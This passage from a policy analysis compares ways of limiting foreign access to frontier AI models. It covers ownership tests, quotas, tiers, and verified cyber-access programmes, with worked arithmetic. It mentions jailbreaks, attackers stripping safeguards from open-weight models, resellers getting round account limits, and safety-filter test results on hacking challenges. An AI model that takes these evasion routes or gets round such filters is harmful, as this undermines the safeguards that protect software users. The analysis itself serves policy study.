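**Current owner.** Ownership is easier to look up than training history, at least for a private model, but it is also the easiest fact to change. A Chinese developer could sell its model to a new company in Singapore for a nominal price and keep working on it under contract. China's registration duty would apply to that sale if the technology was listed, so the Chinese government might learn of the sale before the US government did. Ownership is even less clear for an open-weight model, because the licence may let thousands of companies use and modify the weights without buying the model.

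If the concern is hidden behaviour, the base developer is the most relevant of the three, because retraining doesn't reliably remove everything the first developer put in. The base developer is also the most relevant for dependence. Cursor's owner is American, but if Cursor wants a better version of Kimi to build on, it has to wait for Moonshot. None of the three rules helps much with data leaks, because that risk depends on who runs the computers.

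An agency could ask suppliers to declare every base model they used, penalize false answers, and judge the risk case by case. The agency would learn more from this than from a single country label, but it would still have to rely on suppliers' honesty, since outsiders often can't check which base models a supplier used.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Neither government can control who uses a model once its weights are published. Deleting the file from a website doesn't affect the copies people have already made. Those copies run without contacting the developer, so the developer has no account to close. Lambert and Brand counted more than a billion downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, too many for any agency to trace every copy.

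China's draft exempts technology that is already public. As ChinaTalk notes, the exemption gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the catalogue becomes final. They would still have to register first, but they would not need the licence that might be required later.

A foreign company that built its product on Qwen risks losing access to the weights of the next version. That loss would matter a good deal for programming tools that compete on quality but very little for software that sorts customer complaints.

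American officials can ban an agency from running a Chinese model and check the agency's systems. But a private company that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers may leave no billing record. This is one reason the committees found Chinese models so hard to track in the American economy.

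## Comparing designs for limits on frontier model access

As long as a model's weights stay private, a rule-maker can decide what to limit, whose origin counts, what form the limit takes, who checks it and how it ends. The Commerce Department made few of these choices itself in June 2026 because it used export law, which already included a nationality test.

### What to limit

The choice of what to limit should depend on how much use the harm requires. An attacker who wants one working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) may need only a few requests, so a volume cap would barely hinder them. Distillation takes millions of requests, so limiting volume makes more sense, but a cap on each account is easy to evade. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day. Under a limit of 200 requests a day per account, it would have needed about 15,000 accounts,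 fewer than the roughly 25,000 Anthropic accused it of using. A volume limit works only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same operation.

Limiting all use makes sense if nobody can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, or if the safeguards meant to do so have failed. Commerce apparently believed in June that Fable 5's safeguards had failed. Otherwise, a developer can block certain capabilities and leave the rest of the model open. Anthropic does this with classifiers, small automated systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they catch more harmful ones. This hinders programmers whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

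A government can limit access to a model's weights only before they are published. A limit on early access gives those who have the model a temporary head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says many other companies would probably have models like its Mythos preview within 6 to 12 months of June, so a head start with that model would last a year at most. Glasswing partners used the time to find at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. But Anthropic says checking, reporting and fixing flaws is now the slow part, so the number found probably overstates how much safer the software became in those months.

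### Whose origin, and in what form

The test of origin should depend on the reason for the limit. If the worry is that a government can compel a company to hand over what it learns, the rule should be based on the company's headquarters or parent. If a ministry fears depending on a foreign supplier, the developer's country matters more. Location is useful mainly because a provider can estimate it with little effort. Nationality fits few of the reasons governments have given, since a passport doesn't show who someone works for.

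A ban is the easiest limit to write. A usage quota would work badly against the people a government is most worried about, even though it sounds gentler. If a country used up its monthly quota of tokens on the 20th, a hospital would lose the model along with everybody else. To avoid this, the developer could raise the price until demand fit the quota, and it would keep the extra money, as Japanese carmakers did in the 1980s. But an attacker who needs few tokens and will pay a lot for them would be among the last to lose access.

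Tiers let a government treat allies better than other countries, but it has to decide which countries belong in each tier, and the Diffusion Rule put European Union members in different tiers. Case-by-case licences allow for judgement, but each one takes an official's time, so they suit a few hundred large customers better than millions of small ones. An advantage of delayed release is that excluded users know when they will get the model, if the rule gives a date.

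### Who checks, and how the limit ends

A provider can see what an account does, a government may know that a company works for a foreign military, and an employer knows its own staff. OpenAI's Daybreak, a programme for cybersecurity work, divides decisions about access accordingly. OpenAI approves an organisation, and the organisation's administrators then choose which employees and projects may use the extra abilities. The weakness is that a provider loses a sale whenever it turns a customer away.

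Limits have ended in several ways. Commerce lifted the June order by letter after 18 days. BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but took another 18 months to rescind it. The government raised the supercomputer limits seven times as ordinary machines caught up. Companies could not have predicted any of these dates. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open model was a better design, because it tied the end of a limit to the reason for having it.

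### Six designs side by side

| Design | Main way around it | Burden on lawful users | Checking needed | Effect on allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality ban | Permitted nationals share access or answers | Harmless foreigners lose the model; citizens must prove they are citizens | Citizenship or residence status of every user | Cuts them off unless the rule exempts them |
| Usage quota per country | Sending requests through a country with quota left | Higher prices, or no access once the quota runs out | Origin of every request and a running national total | Depends on the size of the quota |
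| Country tiers | Resellers and new companies in a better tier | Light in the top tier, heavy in the others | Location and parent company | Divides allies that land in different tiers |
| Headquarters test with licences | Shell companies, resellers, moved headquarters | Paperwork for companies; delay for those with a restricted parent | Ownership records, sometimes of customers' customers | Spares most allied companies but makes some of them do the checking |
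| Capability limits for everyone, verified access to the rest | Stolen or shared approved accounts; ways past the filters; open-weight models | Wrongly blocked requests for everyone; applications for specialists | Identity and work of those who want more | Small if allied organisations can qualify |
| Delayed release abroad | Sharing by people who already have the model | A wait, which hurts most in fast-moving work | Origin of each user until the delay ends | Puts their companies behind by the length of the delay |

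The nationality ban is the hardest to check because providers must know every user's nationality, which they normally don't. Capability limits require much less information, since providers only have to check users who ask for the restricted abilities, and most people never do.

Governments or companies have used four of these designs. Commerce tried the nationality ban, but because of Anthropic's shutdown, it was never applied selectively. Tiers governed supercomputer exports from 1996. Headquarters tests have applied to chips since 2023 and to Claude since September 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both run verified access.

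Nobody has set a usage quota by country for a frontier model, and the nearest equivalent is a private rule about rented chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November 2026 that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. If Nvidia measures business by computing power, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. That is more than six times what one Chinese company may rent without a licence under BIS's new control. The limit also rises when the operator signs up more non-Chinese customers. It is unclear how well Nvidia can check compliance.

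Delayed release abroad is also largely untried as a formal rule, although some foreign users have experienced it. When US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, Glasswing members in other countries had to wait for further talks, with no date set. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, so that people could study the effects of each release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats the GPT-2 release as the precedent for today's staged releases, but that delay was the same in every country.

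Congress has considered two other designs. The No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025 covers only federal agencies. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would mostly grant power to BIS, which would still have to decide whom to license and on what terms.

### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June. The company chose partners largely by how much damage an attack on their software would do. It estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of these partners. The new partners came from countries including Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*.

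On 6 October Anthropic combined Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. OpenAI started Daybreak in May and added two levels, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
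|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A few organisations | Also tests on power grids, flight systems and the like |
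| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals from some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Also simulated attacks and models specialised in cybersecurity |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the effect of its access tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges. With ordinary access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

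Someone who lies to get into the lowest tier gains little help with a complicated attack, while Red Team approval raises the success rate from 8 to 68 per cent. The design therefore depends heavily on approving the right organisations. The challenges were all attacks, so the results don't measure how often the filters obstruct honest defensive work.

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device whose secret code the owner cannot copy. OpenAI also forbids approved users to resell their access or build it into products for customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model, an organisation needs separate approval and can connect only from listed internet addresses. These measures make it much harder to sell one account to hundreds of strangers, as the resellers of Claude did, but they don't prevent an approved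 user from running a query for a friend.

Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This addresses a gap, since the virologists in unsupported countries reached Claude through a service that kept no records. The requirement also puts off organisations with confidential code, and Anthropic exempts some that already had permission to use its strongest models without data retention.

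National origin can still affect access under both programmes. Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government, which may or may not treat a French grid operator like an American one. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot tell applicants why their verification failed. A refused applicant may therefore never learn whether their country was a factor, so a capability limit can conceal an origin test more easily than an open ban can.

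Allied defenders have received considerable access to frontier models. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published by OpenAI, says the company has given its cyber models to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and that Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, which MikroTik then fixed. OpenAI is promoting its own product, but the fixes are real and protect routers in every country. A US ban based on nationality would have shut out the Polish team.

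Some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who strip the safeguards from open-weight models, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). They have a point, and it gets stronger as open models improve. A filter on a closed model denies attackers only that model's advantage over the best unfiltered one, and defenders waiting for approval lose the same advantage.

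Verified access programmes will also be harder to police as they grow. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need advanced cyber tools. A developer can get to know 200 partners, but vetting 200,000 would begin to resemble open registration with more paperwork. If one in a thousand of those partners leaked or misused its access (a rate chosen for illustration), the developer would have 200 cases to find.

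### A worked comparison

The net-denial formula from the first section, applied here to invented inputs, shows how two of the designs could compare. The nationality ban initially blocks more use because it also covers foreigners who work for permitted companies. The headquarters test comes with reseller checks that reduce diversion, but companies can move their headquarters more easily than people can change nationality.

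| | Nationality ban | Headquarters test with reseller checks |
|---|---|---|
| Units blocked at first (B) | 1,000 | 900 |
| Share diverted (d) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Share relocated (r) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share substituted (s) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Net denial if the substitute is 80% as good (q = 0.8) | 300 | 360 |
| Net denial if the substitute is just as good (q = 1) | 200 | 270 |

For q = 0.8 the sums are:

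**Nationality ban: 1,000 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 300**

**Headquarters test: 900 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 360**

The headquarters test denies 60 more units than the ban, even though it blocks 100 fewer. Relative to the ban's 300 units denied, blocking fewer units subtracts 30 and extra relocation subtracts 45, but lower diversion adds 135. If the reseller checks reduced diversion only to about 0.17, the two designs would deny the same number of units.

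The headquarters test's advantage at denying access in the table comes entirely from its reseller checks. If the nationality ban had the same checks, its d would also fall to 0.10, and it would deny 450 units. A government choosing between definitions of "foreign" might do better to focus on resellers, whichever definition it picks.

A perfect substitute reduces the effect of both designs by the same amount. The ban loses a third of its remaining effect and the headquarters test loses a quarter, because the ban had less effect left after diversion and relocation.

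Net denial also doesn't measure how harmful each use would have been. Suppose ten of the ban's 1,000 blocked units would have gone into serious attacks. Diversion and relocation return 300 units, and a determined attacker is more likely than a curious student to use those routes. All ten units could be among the 300, and the ban would then prevent none of the attacks despite denying a lot of use.

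The formula also leaves out delay. A user who takes six months to find a reseller counts the same as someone who finds one overnight, although six months may be enough for a bank to fix its software.

The largest omission is probably the burden on people the rule isn't aimed at. Under a nationality ban, Americans have to prove that they are American. If a million of them spend ten minutes each, the total is about 167,000 hours. If a headquarters test takes 20,000 business customers two hours each, the total is 40,000 hours. These numbers are also invented, but the ban will usually require more checking because it applies to every person rather than every company.

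### For and against origin as a criterion

Speed is the most practical reason to limit access by national origin. Officials can name a country in an afternoon, whereas Fable 5 did not return with a better filter until 1 July, 19 days after the order. In June, however, the speed came from shutting the model down for everyone. A short hold on all use would have been just as fast without a nationality rule. A limit by origin is quick to apply only where the provider already knows users' origin, as with a list of supported countries.

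Defenders of origin tests also value the tests' simplicity. Anybody can look up whether a country is on a list, while deciding whether a particular customer is dangerous takes expertise and invites argument. The rules around the list are less simple, because they have to account for parent companies, owners who move and models that change hands. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the November rule, says that the rule came with a 132-page manual.

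The best argument for limiting access by national origin is that intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign government is directing an attack or forcing its companies to help, which nothing in an individual account would show. A state can also be more patient and employ more skilled people than most criminals, so each use by a state may do more harm. If most of the danger comes from a few governments, it seems unreasonable to ignore which country a customer answers to.

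A user's origin can be informative and still be a poor basis for exclusion. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and knows every user's origin. Five per cent of the accounts come from country A, where one in 1,000 is dangerous, against one in 10,000 elsewhere. (These rates are invented and favour the case for exclusion.) Country A then has 50 dangerous accounts and the rest of the world has 95. Excluding country A removes about a third of the danger and shuts out 49,950 harmless users. The provider could instead treat origin as one warning sign among several, look more closely at accounts from country A, and keep most of those customers.

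A government could reasonably argue that preventing a single attack that could shut down a power grid justifies excluding 49,950 other users, provided the exclusion stops the attackers. But an origin rule is most likely to miss state-backed users, because they are best able to pay resellers and set up shell companies.

There is also a moral objection to nationality rules, which penalise people for something they mostly cannot change, regardless of what they have done. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from models that some of them had presumably worked on. Such rules can also drive away people they formally allow in, as the 1924 quotas seem to have done with scientists.

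Export law has always treated foreigners differently from citizens, and its defenders can fairly argue that access to a commercial product matters less than the right to enter a country. A headquarters test better answers the objection to treating people differently by nationality, because it applies to companies and leaves individuals free to use the model privately. But it still stops the staff of a Chinese-owned hotel in Paris from using the model at work, though they have no say in who owns the hotel.

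Allies object more to the loss of trust. RUSI argues that the June cut-off showed every allied user that Washington could remove a frontier model overnight, and that opaque limits will push countries towards national AI programmes and Chinese open-weight models. It mentions a group of British companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, that plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". It is unclear how many of these plans will produce a competitive model, and RUSI doubts that countries can achieve full independence.

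US officials could argue that allies complain but keep buying. OpenRouter traffic in June supports this, since it showed no general move away from American models. But ministries have the most reason to worry, and a month of traffic doesn't show how they are planning their systems for the next ten years.

According to RUSI, Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That promise offers some protection against a rule that takes effect slowly, but it would have been little help on 12 June, when Commerce reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

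On balance, the most defensible use of national origin is to justify closer checks on a large corporate customer, and the least defensible is to refuse an individual on that basis alone.

### Criteria, appeals and expiry dates

Under any design, the people affected need to know what would give them access or exclude them. RUSI contrasts the secret threshold in the executive order of June 2026 with the EU's AI Act, a published law that specifies when the EU's AI Office may demand information about a model or test it. Officials can keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, what sort of result triggers a limit and what a trusted partner has to do to qualify. RUSI complains that "trusted partner" is now a political label rather than a technical one.

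A possible trigger already exists in draft. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A government could publish the score above which it will intervene. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first point because eight other models could produce the same exploit. Someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring, since a company selling a new product has an incentive to rate its flaws as minor.

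RUSI accepts that the slowness of standards bodies is a fair objection to its proposal. It suggests agreeing on minimum disclosure and published criteria now and leaving formal standards until later. That seems realistic, since Anthropic would have learned more from even a one-page list of criteria than it did from the June letter.

Appeals matter because providers expect to make mistakes. Anthropic says it will occasionally turn down eligible applicants for its security programme, and it has an appeals process. People whose ordinary accounts it has banned can also appeal, but they must log in to the banned account to reach the form. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check. After a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue, apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to readmit them.

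A useful appeal needs a reason for the refusal, a deadline and a second person who can change the decision. Because a reseller can learn from the reason which signal exposed it, the provider could say which requirement an applicant failed but not how it found out. When a government sets the limit, the user also needs a way to appeal to the government, since the company may be unable to grant an exception even if it agrees with the user.

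An expiry date requires officials to show that a limit is still needed, rather than leaving excluded users to persuade them to remove it. A limit on abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos preview could reasonably last 6 to 12 months, the time in which Anthropic estimates rivals would match the model, or end sooner if an open-weight model catches up first. RUSI likewise asks whether the executive order's 30 days of early government access is the time officials need for a review or merely the time they managed to negotiate.

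Expiry dates suit limits on API access better than limits on model weights. A government that lets an API limit lapse can impose a new one if problems follow. But if a limit on weights lapses and the developer publishes them, the government cannot get them back, so that limit should end only when officials actively decide to end it. Automatic renewal is also a danger, because extending a limit every year without fresh evidence largely defeats the purpose of an expiry date.

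### Measuring diverted flows

To know whether a limit works, a rule-maker has to replace the invented shares in the worked comparison with measured ones. For chips, import statistics give an early sign. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand entered the lists of the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review. The statistics don't distinguish between chips that were smuggled, chips that operators rented to Chinese companies and chips that local customers wanted, so somebody still has to visit data centres and count the chips.

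Model use leaves no customs record, but a provider could estimate how many of its permitted accounts resell access by examining a random sample. If it examined 500 accounts and found 15 resellers, it would estimate that 3 per cent of permitted accounts were resellers, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, or between 1,500 and 4,500 accounts out of 100,000. It should also record how much traffic each reseller carries, because one busy reseller can matter more than a hundred people who share a password. The estimate will be too low if the examination misses some resellers. An outside auditor should be able to check it, since a high figure would embarrass both the provider and the government.

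To calculate d from the resold traffic, the auditor also needs to know how much the excluded group used the model before the limit, and only the provider can record that in time. Fable 5 had been on sale for just three days before the June order, so even a careful audit would have had almost no earlier usage to compare with.
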